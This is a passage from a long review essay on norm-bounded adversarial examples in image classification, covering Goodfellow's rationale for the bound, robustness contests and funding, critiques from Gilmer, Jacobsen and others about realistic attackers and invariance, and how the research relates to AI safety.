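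Epsilon has to be small enough for the copied label to be right. Given the gap of 0.76 that Goodfellow measured between different MNIST digits (leaving out the 1s, many of which look like 7s), no picture can be within reach of two different digits if epsilon is below 0.38. The usual limit of 0.3 therefore never gives one picture two labels. (A copied label can still be wrong if the attack destroys the object, as happened with some of the CIFAR-10 pictures that Bartoldson's group examined.)

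Goodfellow called it a common misconception that the changes are supposed to be too small to see. The aim was to make epsilon as large as possible without changing the correct label, so that the test covered as many pictures as possible. Even so, it covers a tiny fraction of all possible pictures. Most MNIST pixels are pure black or pure white, so a limit of 0.3 covers about three tenths of each pixel's range. With 784 pixels, the pictures within that limit of a given labelled digit make up about $0.3^{784}$, or $10^{-410}$, of all possible pictures. For all 70,000 digits in the collection, the total is about $10^{-405}$. Nearly all the remaining pictures are meaningless static, but some are 3s written in ways that the collection doesn't contain.

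Testing a classifier in realistic new conditions takes much more effort than testing it under a norm bound, because someone has to decide which conditions matter, find examples and label them. Even ordinary photographs take work. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues organised a contest for the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference, described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), and wanted pictures that no competitor had seen. They collected 6,000, labelled them with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand, but these were still the kind of pictures ImageNet already had. To test the cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems*, they would also have needed to choose offices and pets, and a critic could have objected that real offices are different. A norm bound leaves less room for such arguments, because any two groups that use CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 can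 compare their scores directly.

Changes other than norm-bounded ones also preserve labels. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after someone adds artificial fog or rotates it by a few degrees, and benchmarks such as ImageNet-C depend on this. Free labels therefore don't fully explain why researchers studied norm-bounded changes more than changes like fog.

### An objective that a computer can attack

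A norm bound defines a space that an attacker can search using the same mathematics that trains the network, whereas a benchmark with artificial fog is a fixed set of pictures. Carlini told the alignment researchers that there is basically one way to make adversarial examples, gradient descent: "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." A security expert searching an ordinary compiled program for bugs has no such method and must look for them one at a time, while Carlini could judge a new defence for image classifiers in about two days.

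A forum post, *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, similarly guesses that the subject is popular because one short equation defines the problem and working on it requires no specialist knowledge of roads or medicine. A newcomer with a standard dataset and a graphics card could start at once.

The formulation also has scientific advantages. Carlini and colleagues argued in their 2019 guide that without a threat model, a claim that a defence works is often either impossible or trivial to refute. A norm bound makes the claim precise, because the worst-case loss within epsilon is well defined even when it is infeasible to compute. Researchers can also prove theorems about it, as Cohen's group did in deriving a certified radius for randomised smoothing. It is hard to imagine a comparable theorem about moving a system into a new setting, such as an office.

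Carlini and colleagues admitted that the norm-bounded threat model is "highly limited" and does not perfectly match real threats. They defended it on the grounds that a system that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too. This holds if the realistic attacker can make every change that the bounded attacker can:

$$\{x':\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon\}\subseteq A(x)$$

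If the attacker's options $A(x)$ include every image within epsilon of the original, the worst-case error over $A(x)$ is at least as high as the worst-case error in the norm-bounded test, because a larger set of options can't lower it. This condition holds for someone who uploads an image file, since they can set every pixel. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't control each pixel that the camera records, so a classifier might fail the norm-bounded test and still resist stickers. In either case, a classifier that passes the test may still fail on images in $A(x)$ that are further than epsilon from the original.

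### The toy game and its disappointing outcome

Goodfellow did not expect real attackers to stay within the bound. In the lecture, he introduced norm balls, the sets of pictures within epsilon of an original, as "a toy game" and as the field's drosophila, the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. He presented them as a tool for basic research, "not a current, applied security problem".

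The difficulty of the game depends on who moves first. If the attacker does, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins, as happened with text CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites used to keep programs out, which machine learning had broken by 2013. If the defender moves first, the attacker can adapt to the defence, and Goodfellow considered this the main reason the problem was still unsolved.

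Goodfellow had hoped that something simple, perhaps a Bayesian neural network, would solve the problem and do well both on pictures that label propagation can label and on pictures that are hard to label. Instead, the best results came from optimising the test score directly, by training on the same kinds of change that the test used. These defences, including the certified ones, did not work outside the norm ball. Attackers could break Mądry's MNIST network, which was highly robust in L-infinity, by switching to changes bounded in L1. Goodfellow called the outcome disappointing and recommended looking for indirect methods, such as label smoothing, which trains a network to be less certain of its answers. Goodfellow thought a practical way to measure performance in more realistic scenarios would be one of the best contributions anyone could make.

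Three months later, Goodfellow joined an attempt to provide one. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest with no norm bound at all. Paul Christiano, one of the people who had written *Concrete Problems*, was also on the team. The rules were:

1. A defender submits a program that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain" for any picture. It must answer correctly on at least 80 percent of a private set of ordinary pictures, so it can't simply abstain every time.
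2. Attackers receive everything, including the training code, and may submit any picture they like.
3. Human judges look at each picture. If all of them agree that it clearly shows a bird and the program answers "bicycle", or the reverse, the defence is broken.
4. The first defence to survive for 90 days wins half the prize pool.

The goal was a system that makes no confident mistakes, which is close to what Taylor and colleagues had asked for at MIRI. Abstaining serves the same purpose as a KWIK learner's "I don't know." Brown and colleagues expected such a system to be safer against accidents as well as attacks.

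But because people had to judge every picture, the organisers planned to accept at most ten attacks a day from each team. In the final round of the NIPS contest, where no one had to judge the altered pictures, each attack program altered 5,000 of them. Judging that many at ten a day would have taken 500 days.

Unrestricted attacks remained a minority interest. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), which describes another contest, says they were still insufficiently studied, although real attackers need not keep their changes small. *SCOOTER* (2025) proposes a framework for human evaluation of such attacks and says that researchers discuss them imprecisely. Its own definition requires a reference image and a change that people don't notice, which excludes images made from scratch. The term "unrestricted" had therefore come to include attacks that again start from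 a given image.

Brown's contest is a rough test of the labelling explanation. It had well-known organisers, open-source code and a promised prize, but no automatic labels, and it didn't change what most of the field worked on. However, the unrestricted problem is also much harder, so researchers may have stayed away because they saw no chance of winning.

### Competitions, tools and pictures

Kurakin and colleagues organised the NIPS contest because researchers couldn't easily judge their own work. An attack might succeed only because its inventor had implemented the defence badly, and a defence might survive only because nobody had tried the right attack. The contest therefore set independent teams against each other. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), which describes the winning defence, reports 107 defence teams, 91 untargeted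 attacks and 65 targeted ones. In the final round, the 156 attacks would have produced 780,000 altered pictures, and the defences would have given more than 83 million answers. Label propagation made it possible to mark them all automatically.

The contest's scoring was less demanding than the worst-case formula. As *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains, the attackers had to keep within an L-infinity bound and could not interact with the defences, and a defence's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks. The winner did very well on average, but its accuracy fell as low as 11.8 percent against some attacks. It removed noise from the picture, and Kurakin and colleagues noted that such defences fail when the attacker knows about them.

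Shared software also made this research easier to start. Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot developed CleverHans, a free library with standard versions of the main attacks, and OpenAI's 2017 post and Goodfellow's lecture recommended it to newcomers. It was named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. Goodfellow thought that image classifiers, too, often got the right answer for the wrong reason.

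Researchers could publish a paper by proposing a new defence or by breaking an existing one. Carlini estimated in *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving?* (2020) that each recent round of the three main machine learning conferences had received between 50 and 100 proposed defences, more than the qualified reviewers could handle. Carlini wrote many papers showing that published defences didn't work, and for a talk to alignment researchers broke one from a leading security conference by changing a single character of code. These incentives help explain why the subject kept growing after it became popular, but researchers would have had the same incentives to work on any problem with quick experiments and a clear score.

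The pictures were also memorable. In one of Carlini's examples, a network identifies a tabby cat with 88 percent confidence, but after a change that people can hardly see, it is 99 percent confident that the cat is guacamole. The forum post suggests that such pictures are funny because a tiny cause has an absurd effect, and comforting because people still see the cat. Their appeal may well have attracted readers and students, though the post only speculates about this. It would also have favoured the smallest possible changes, whereas label propagation was meant to use the largest. The common belief that adversarial changes have to be invisible may come more from the pictures than from Goodfellow's reasons for the bound.

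### Grants that followed the papers

Two large funders supported the field. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, included this work in its programme on risks from advanced AI. It described most of the grants below as supporting adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", for example in *Stanford University Adversarial Robustness Research*. Two of the figures come from Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, and one comes from Longterm Wiki's *University of Southern California*, which reproduces the funder's description.

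| Researcher | University | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | Good Ventures |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | Longterm Wiki |
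| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Good Ventures |

The seven grants total about $3.75 million. They probably did little to make the norm bound popular, because the recipients included people already known for such work. Mądry's training method dates from 2017, Kolter co-wrote the 2019 paper on randomised smoothing, and Xie took part in the NIPS contest, while the grant to Jia dates from August 2021. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have insisted on the bound either. It defined adversarial examples in Raghunathan's grant simply as inputs optimised to cause mistakes, and Jia's grant also covered generalisation to out-of-distribution inputs. Catherine Olsson, who investigated several of the grants, had helped organise the bird-or-bicycle contest.

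The other funder was DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA (2019) announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme that February. The chip maker Intel led one GARD team with Georgia Tech, in a four-year project that Intel described as "multimillion-dollar". GARD was partly a reaction against the usual research. According to the programme's web page, *GARD*, most work concentrated on imperceptible changes, and tests often used simplistic measures "that may not be relevant to security". DARPA wanted defences against broad categories of attack and tests based on realistic scenarios. DARPA (2021) released tools for this work that December, more than four years after researchers had started using CleverHans. The tools included a testbed for defences and a collection of photographs with printed patches designed to fool object detectors.

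### Support from safety researchers

OpenAI's February 2017 post called adversarial examples a concrete problem in AI safety and recommended working on them partly because they were hard enough to require serious research. It also tried to connect them to the usual AI safety question of how to make agents much more intelligent than humans behave as their designers intend, since adversarial examples show that even simple systems already behave in unintended ways. The post's examples included game-playing agents, one of which moved its paddle down instead of up in Pong after a change too subtle for a person to notice.

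This argument shows that both problems involve a gap between what designers want and what a system does, but not that solving one would help with the other. A network could label every slightly altered panda correctly and still handle an unfamiliar animal badly.

Viktoriya Krakovna, who later helped to create *AI Safety Gridworlds*, also took an interest. Krakovna (2017), in *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, reviewed new attacks and defences for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Krakovna worried that altered images might stop self-driving cars from recognising pedestrians, and thought attackers were still ahead but defenders were beginning to catch up. (The defences that Athalye's group broke the following year suggest that this was too hopeful.)

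Kurakin and colleagues made a more direct argument in their report on the NIPS contest. They expected AI systems to become much more powerful and warned that attackers might use similar weaknesses to take control of them, so they called robustness to adversarial examples "an important part of the AI safety problem". The threat is a person hijacking the system, which *Concrete Problems* had classed as a security problem rather than an accident.

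### How much of the literature

According to Waseda University's *New pages*, Carlini's public list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025. A group at the university has continued the list with a program that selects similar papers, and had added 2,806 by 1 September 2026. The list includes work without a norm bound, and nobody seems to have counted the norm-bounded papers separately, so the evidence that they were the majority comes from researchers' descriptions of the field. Goodfellow said in 2018 that most research on adversarial examples used the toy game, and Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most defences assumed small changes to ordinary inputs.

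*AI safety*, a survey by Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) of papers published up to 2019, found strong growth in research on adversarial robustness and described safe exploration and distributional shift as smaller, emerging topics. But its database search terms exaggerate the difference. A paper counted towards adversarial robustness if it contained the phrase "adversarial examples", but counted towards distributional shift only if it contained "artificial intelligence", "distributional shift" and either "generalization" or "safety". The search would therefore have missed papers that used "covariate shift" or "out-of-distribution" instead of "distributional shift".

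The results were quite different in *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), which sorted 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, selected from searches completed in November 2023, by the kind of risk they addressed. Noise and outliers made up the largest of the eight categories. Adversarial attacks came sixth, behind unsafe exploration and just ahead of distributions that change over time.

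The two surveys measured different things. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept only papers that were motivated by the need for safe AI, which a paper on a new CIFAR-10 attack may never mention. Their categories also split up the concerns of *Concrete Problems*. For example, they put Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector of unfamiliar inputs under noise and outliers rather than under changing distributions. Most likely, adversarial examples made up a very large part of machine learning research on robustness, but a modest part of the research presented as AI safety.

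### Separate origins and a shared word

Research on adversarial examples predates the safety lists, so machine learning researchers could not have started by taking a broad problem from those lists and narrowing it. Goodfellow's earliest written record of Szegedy's discovery is an email from 2012. Label propagation and the L-infinity bound go back to the 2014 paper on the fast gradient sign method, and *Concrete Problems* appeared in June 2016. Carlini and colleagues, like Biggio and Roli, traced their subject back to 2004.

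The two lines of research shared one argument. Carlini and colleagues gave three reasons for studying defences: to stop real attackers, to measure the gap between machines and people, and to estimate how badly a system can fail. The third reason also applies to accidents. If a determined attacker can't make a system fail, it is very unlikely to fail by chance. But this is true only of the inputs the attacker was allowed to try. No photograph of an office dog is within 8/255 of a photograph of an empty factory floor, so a norm-bounded attack would never have tested the cleaning robot on images of dogs.

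From 2017 onwards, people increasingly used "robustness" for both subjects. Juric and colleagues defined it as "designing systems withstanding perturbations" and put safe exploration and distributional shift under the same heading. In 2021 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published a series of introductions to AI safety. The one on robustness introduces the broad problem with a classifier for cats and dogs that can't recognise a fish. It then focuses mainly on adversarial examples and describes a safety approach to the failures they cause. A separate introduction covers uncertainty, which was half of what *Concrete Problems* had asked for under robustness to distributional shift. A reader who learned the term from this series could easily conclude that safety researchers had always mainly wanted protection from adversarial examples.

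Some researchers moved from the broad problem to the narrow one. Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and in 2018 published a certified defence against small L-infinity changes with Aditi Raghunathan and Percy Liang. Steinhardt also worked with three colleagues on attacks that a defence had not anticipated. Open Philanthropy paid the group $2,351 for technology costs and described the project as a study of "robustness to unforeseen adversaries".

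## Whether norm bounds describe a realistic attacker

Under the norm-bounded threat model, the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for real attackers who work under these rules. They found the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences, many of which presented small changes as a security risk. They concluded that most of this work had no link to any specific security concern. Goodfellow, who had called norm balls a toy game in the 2018 lecture, co-wrote the paper but disagreed with part of it.

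### How much freedom attackers have

Gilmer and colleagues classified attackers by whether they must start from an input someone else chose and by what constraints the input they submit must meet.

| Kind of input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can see the difference | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
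| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that fools a face recognition camera without alarming the guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that delivers a certain content or function | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | A mask held up to a stolen phone |

Someone pirating a pay-per-view boxing match has to get the stream past an automatic copyright filter, but the viewers want it to get through and will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border. Pirates have also filmed television screens and hidden whole films inside 360-degree videos. Some spammers draw an advertisement from scratch as an image, so there is no original from which to measure a change.

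In the face recognition example, the guards don't know what the banned people look like. They only check that everyone's face is visible and that nobody behaves oddly. A banned person can therefore wear any disguise that looks like a real face, because the guards never see the face underneath.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service whose attackers would need to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original. They found none, but allowed that a case might turn up later. A less visible change can help an attacker, who may be able to deny it or use it for longer before anyone notices. But if an invisible change fails, the attacker can still try a visible one or start from a different picture.

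### Cheaper ways to get the same result

Papers on defences often mention an attacker who alters a stop sign so subtly that only a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down works in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing and misleading signs anyway, because signs blow down in the wind and shops sell T-shirts with road signs printed on them. In a footnote to their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues added that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

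An earlier paper had suggested that a forger could alter a cheque so that a neural network reads a larger amount than a person would. Gilmer and colleagues replied that cheque fraud already works without fooling any network, and that a bank will reverse the payment sooner if a teller looks at the picture and sees a different amount. The forger may do better to write a convincing 7 than to alter a 3 so that only the classifier reads it as a 7. Likewise, a driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets can buy a spray meant to overexpose photographs of the number plate, which would also defeat a person who reviews the pictures.

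These arguments concern what a sensible attacker would do, but *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) looked at what some attackers had done. A security company gave the researchers access to the logs of a commercial detector that uses image classifiers to spot phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these before they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The other 4,500 or so were unlike the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

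The people behind the 100 pages used simple tricks, sometimes several at once. They restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left the name out on 16. One page misspelled "Password" as "Passwrd". Phishers have used such methods for decades to stop software from reading text. Apruzzese and colleagues couldn't rule out that someone had computed a gradient, and their sample may well understate such attacks because it contained only pages that left the detector unsure. A good gradient-based attack would make the detector confidently wrong, so the page would not have reached the analysts.

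Real systems also make some attacks harder than they are in the norm-bounded threat model. On Facebook, a classifier examines the content of a spammer's post only after the post has passed checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual activity. A blocked spammer can't tell which check was responsible. Someone who submits thousands of test images to learn how the classifier behaves is likely to fail the check for automation.

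Query counts, a common measure of the effort an attack takes, can also mislead. In a 2021 contest, four teams got all ten phishing pages past all seven detectors. The winners, a team of two, sent only 320 queries but made their last submission after 42 days, while the third-placed contestant, working alone, sent 608 and finished in 12 days.

Researchers rarely tested their ideas on real systems. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 20 percent included experiments on a real machine learning system, 63 percent used images, and 5 percent dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. In a talk, Carlini (2021) urged researchers to attack real systems, such as content filters and malware detectors, under realistic threat models. On the slide about malware, Carlini wrote that "Lp perturbations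 don't matter" there.

### An attack that changes nothing

Under the norm-bounded rules, the attacker starts with a random picture from the test distribution. Gilmer and colleagues observed that the attacker could submit this picture unchanged and hope the classifier gets it wrong. They called this the test set attack, and every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to it because none had a test error of zero.

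If a classifier errs on a fraction $e$ of ordinary pictures, an attacker who submits such pictures until one is misclassified needs $1/e$ attempts on average. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry's group misclassified 12.7 percent of unaltered pictures, so the attacker needs about 8 attempts. The same architecture with ordinary training misclassified 4.8 percent, which raises the average to about 21. The top-ranked defence on RobustBench now requires about 16 attempts and the best ordinary classifiers about 200, so in both comparisons the defended network is less secure against this attacker.

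People do attack classifiers in roughly this way. Gilmer and colleagues collected Twitter photographs that had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that identifies whether a picture shows a hot dog. The photographs' subjects included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. Presumably few of the photographers knew anything about the app's network.

The paper's general advice was to assume that a defence makes a system less secure if it raises the test error. The intuition was that a classifier is easier to attack if its errors fill more of the space of possible inputs. Goodfellow disagreed in a separate subsection under his own name. The fast gradient sign method produces one altered version of each picture, and these versions take up no volume in the space of inputs, yet an undefended network gets most of them wrong. An attacker can find such errors at once, repeat them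 at will and often use them against other networks. Goodfellow thought these properties usually matter more than volume.

Goodfellow proposed choosing between networks by estimating how often an attacker will be present. If attackers supply a share $q$ of the inputs, the overall error is

$$(1-q)\,e_{\text{clean}}+q\,e_{\text{attack}}$$

On RobustBench, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a clean error of 5.2 percent and an error under attack of 100 percent. The network from Mądry's group has errors of 12.9 and 56 percent. The ordinary network therefore makes fewer mistakes overall unless $q$, the share of inputs that attackers supply, exceeds about 15 percent. The paper includes a similar comparison of three models. One defence, adversarial logit pairing, was worth using if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time. Another defence resisted attack better than the undefended model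 but was not the best choice at any value of $q$.

The formula is a sensible way to compare networks when harm grows with the number of errors, as it does for a spam filter. It is less suitable for a door lock, where an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one error. It also takes $e_{\text{attack}}$ from a norm-bounded test, so it gives the right answer only if real attackers stay within the bound.

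### A test outside the bound

Gilmer and colleagues also tested a defence against an attacker with more freedom. They chose the MNIST network of Mądry's group, which many researchers had failed to break within its L-infinity limit of 0.3. In their scenario, an attacker wants to post embarrassing pictures of another person on a social network and has to get them past an automatic filter. The victim must stay recognisable, but the pictures can otherwise look as odd as the attacker likes. To imitate this with MNIST, the researchers required every altered picture to still clearly show the original digit.

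They first fixed the digit and every pixel within two steps of it, and let the attack change the rest of the background in any way. The network's accuracy fell to 0 percent, so norm-bounded training had given no protection against this attack. A larger epsilon wouldn't have solved the problem, because a norm ball big enough to include these changes would also contain pictures of other digits.

The other attack drew a line across the picture at a random angle and repeated this until the network made an error. It needed no access to the network's weights, architecture or training data, and the median number of attempts before an error was six. Mądry's group had not claimed any resistance to such changes. But if a bank bought the network for its robust accuracy, a customer with a pen could defeat it within minutes.

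### Why small changes can alter the meaning

A norm is a poor measure of how different two pictures look to a person, which removes one possible reason for still using the norm-bounded rules. It can be large for pictures that look alike and small for pictures that look different. Suppose a vertical pen stroke 20 pixels high and 2 pixels wide moves one pixel to the right. Twenty pixels change from ink to paper and another 20 from paper to ink, which gives an L0 change of 40, an L2 change of $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3, and an L-infinity change of 1, the largest possible. Few readers would notice the shift, yet its L2 change is more than twice the distance of 2.83 that Goodfellow had measured between a 4 and a 9.

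*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) studies the opposite case, in which a small change gives the picture a new meaning. One example is a photograph labelled "tennis ball" that also contains a strawberry. An almost invisible change to the photograph has an L2 norm of 24.3, while the change that removes the ball has a norm of only 23.2. A classifier that keeps its answer for all changes up to 24.3 will therefore still answer "tennis ball" after the ball is removed.

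In a usual adversarial example, the right answer $y$ stays the same and the classifier's answer $f$ changes:

$$y(x')=y(x),\qquad f(x')\neq f(x)$$

In what Jacobsen and colleagues call an invariance-based adversarial example, it is the other way round:

$$y(x')\neq y(x),\qquad f(x')=f(x)$$

A classifier that gives every picture the same answer has no adversarial examples of the usual kind, but it has any number of invariance-based ones. A less extreme case is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white. It resists nearly all L-infinity changes below 0.5, since few of them push a pixel over the threshold. But if somebody turns a 1 into a 4 with strokes slightly too faint to cross the threshold, the classifier erases the strokes and still answers "1".

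One defect can produce errors of both kinds. Jacobsen and colleagues considered a classifier that has to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions, but ignores 10 of the coordinates. An attacker can take a point on the larger sphere, reduce the coordinates the classifier uses, and increase the ignored ones so that the point stays on the larger sphere but the classifier places it on the smaller one. The attacker can also move a point from the smaller sphere to the larger one by increasing only the ignored coordinates, without changing the classifier's output. The usual robustness test would find only the errors that start from the larger sphere.

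To see whether this happens with real pictures, the researchers took MNIST digits and tried to change what people saw in them:

1. Take a test digit, say an 8, and compare it with training pictures of other digits. Rotate each of those by up to 20 degrees, and shift, slant or resize it, to find the closest match, perhaps a 3.
2. For an L0 attack, group the pixels that differ into patches and copy only the patches needed to make the 8 look like a 3. This changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.
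3. For an L-infinity attack, move every pixel towards the matching picture by at most 0.3.

Forty people then labelled a mixture of unaltered and altered digits. The most common human answer differed from the original label for 55 percent of the L0 changes and 21 percent of the L-infinity changes. When at least 70 percent of the people who saw a digit had to agree on the same new label, the figures were 48 and 14 percent. For 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, everyone gave the right answer, and more than 90 percent did for the other two.

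The L-infinity result is a problem for label propagation because Goodfellow's measurements had suggested that an epsilon of 0.3 was safe on MNIST. An image can be much closer to a particular 3 than to any 7 in the dataset and still look like a 7 to a person, in which case the benchmark counts the person's answer as an error.

Jacobsen and colleagues also concluded that robust training makes networks more vulnerable to invariance-based examples, but their evidence for this is weaker. On the 55 successful L0 changes, an undefended network's predictions matched the new human label 54 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for a network designed to resist L0 changes, a difference of about nine pictures. Another defended network reached 58 percent. On the 21 successful L-infinity changes, the undefended network never matched the human label, and the defended networks together matched it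 on only one picture. Much the same team followed up with *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). They found small changes that alter the class people assign but provably leave certified networks' predictions unchanged. They also proved that overly invariant classifiers can arise because standard datasets contain features that predict the label too robustly.

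### Measuring direction as well as size

If size alone can't separate harmless changes from those that alter the label, a measure could also take account of direction. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, rate a change by how far it moves a picture towards pictures of other things. Let $u$ be a direction from the picture $x$ to a training picture with a different label, and let $g(x,u)$ be half the distance between them. The rating of a change $\delta$ is

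$$d(x,\delta)=\max_{u}\;\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{g(x,u)}$$

where $\langle\delta,u\rangle$ is the distance that $\delta$ covers in direction $u$. Suppose the only picture with another label is 4 units away, so that $g$ is 2. A change of length 2.5 straight towards it gets a rating of 1.25. A change of length 10 at right angles gets 0. Changes with a rating above 1 count as unsafe.

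Muthukumar and colleagues compared this measure with L-infinity on ImageNet, using 50 training pictures from each class. Their harmless changes were 150 artificial corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog at different strengths, and their unsafe changes turned one photograph completely into one of something else. Many of the corruptions were as large in L-infinity as the unsafe changes, so no epsilon could allow them and exclude the unsafe changes. The new measure allowed most corruptions and excluded the unsafe changes. DreamSim, a neural network trained on human judgements of similarity, could do this too, but such networks can be attacked.

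Replacing a whole photograph is a much cruder change than turning an 8 into a 3 with 26 pixels, so the experiment doesn't show that the measure would detect Jacobsen's examples. The researchers also retested six defended ImageNet networks, allowing only changes that satisfied both an L-infinity limit of 16/255 and the new limit. Robust accuracy rose from 25 to 32 percent for the best network and from 4 to 17 percent for the worst, which moved up to fifth place. Some rise was to be expected because the attacker had fewer options. The researchers also used AutoAttack and pulled its results back inside the new limit. An attack designed for both limits from the start might find more errors.

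### Norm bounds as a minimum requirement

Carlini and colleagues defended the norm-bounded test as a minimum requirement, arguing that a system that fails it will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. They gave no evidence for this. The argument may not apply to a thief holding a mask up to a stolen phone, or to a malware author, whose changes must keep the program working.

Even where the argument holds, it does little to help a defender choose a network. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network fails the test on every picture and the top-ranked defence fails on about a quarter of them, so an attacker who needs only one error will find one in either. A defender who preferred the defended network for security would have to assume that fewer errors inside the bound mean fewer errors outside it. Carlini and colleagues did not claim this, and the attack on the MNIST background contradicts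 it.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) gave a longer defence in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* They acknowledged the complaint that norm bounds are too strict, because real attackers can make bigger changes, and too generous, because few attackers control every pixel. Their main reply was that nobody can formally define "means the same to a person". A second neural network could assess whether two pictures are similar, but an attacker could then fool both networks, and any proof that relied on the second would be worthless. A norm at least makes proof possible. The same methods also extend to some realistic changes. For example, researchers have certified networks against rotation by bounding the angle instead of the pixel changes. That is a good reason to keep the mathematics, but it doesn't show that a bound of 8/255 per pixel describes any real attack.

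Mangal and colleagues also proved that if an attacker can change each input by at most epsilon, a classifier's accuracy under attack is at least the share of ordinary inputs that it both labels correctly and can certify. A certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same for any change within epsilon. They assume that the right answer stays the same too, so the classifier is still right on every certified input that it labeled correctly before the attack.

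They called the assumption mild, but Jacobsen and colleagues had tested it on MNIST at an epsilon of 0.3, and people changed their answer for about a fifth of the altered digits. In those cases a certificate guarantees a wrong answer. The theorem still holds for any epsilon small enough to preserve the label, but the defender has to check this with people, and a smaller epsilon covers fewer attacks.

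A certified system can also check each input and decline to answer if it can't certify the result. This protects against slight changes to an ordinary picture. But the check applies only to the picture the system receives and can't show what the attacker started from. If the attacker has scribbled over the background until the picture lies deep inside the region that the classifier labels "7", the system may certify that answer.

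### A puzzle or a threat

Some of Mangal's arguments don't depend on an attacker. One is that if a change that is meaningless to people alters a network's answer, the network must be relying on something other than the concept it was supposed to learn. Mangal's example of this general problem is a network that labels a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball next to it. A norm-bounded test could miss this error, because small changes to the pixels don't remove the tennis ball, and the network could give the same wrong answer under all of them.

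In *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), Catherine Olsson, an organiser of the bird-or-bicycle contest, separated the two reasons for studying such errors. An unsolved research problem can be worth working on because nobody understands it, even if no attacker would ever exploit it, while a real-world threat model has to describe what somebody might do. Olsson thought that machine learning experts usually knew the difference but that journalists and policy people often missed it. The papers probably added to the confusion, since Gilmer and colleagues had found that many of them introduced the puzzle as a danger to deployed systems.

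In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini later said that the altered cat image a network classifies as guacamole "is not a real threat" but points to something fundamental about how machine learning models behave. The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains the worry in more detail. People may think they have trained a network to recognise birds when it has learned some strange set of images that happens to include the birds in the test data, and that would matter even if nobody attacked the network.

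This is a better justification for the norm-bounded problem than the stop sign, but it requires different evidence. Researchers have to show that solving the puzzle teaches something that applies beyond it, rather than that a defence stops the attacks people are likely to make. Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers either to describe a realistic attacker, ideally one already attacking a real system, or to give a reason other than security for studying small changes.

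## Whether resistance to small perturbations carries over to other changes in the data

A defence against small perturbations that stops no real attacker could still be useful if it helped a network handle new handwriting, foggy roads or pictures from an unfamiliar camera. Most of the experiments testing this date from 2017 to 2020. Researchers also had a theoretical reason to expect some carry-over, because under certain assumptions a network that makes any errors on randomly altered inputs must also make errors on inputs very close to ordinary ones.

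### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task of distinguishing points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3. The right answer is always known exactly, so nobody has to judge whether an altered input still has the same correct label. Jacobsen's group later used the same task.

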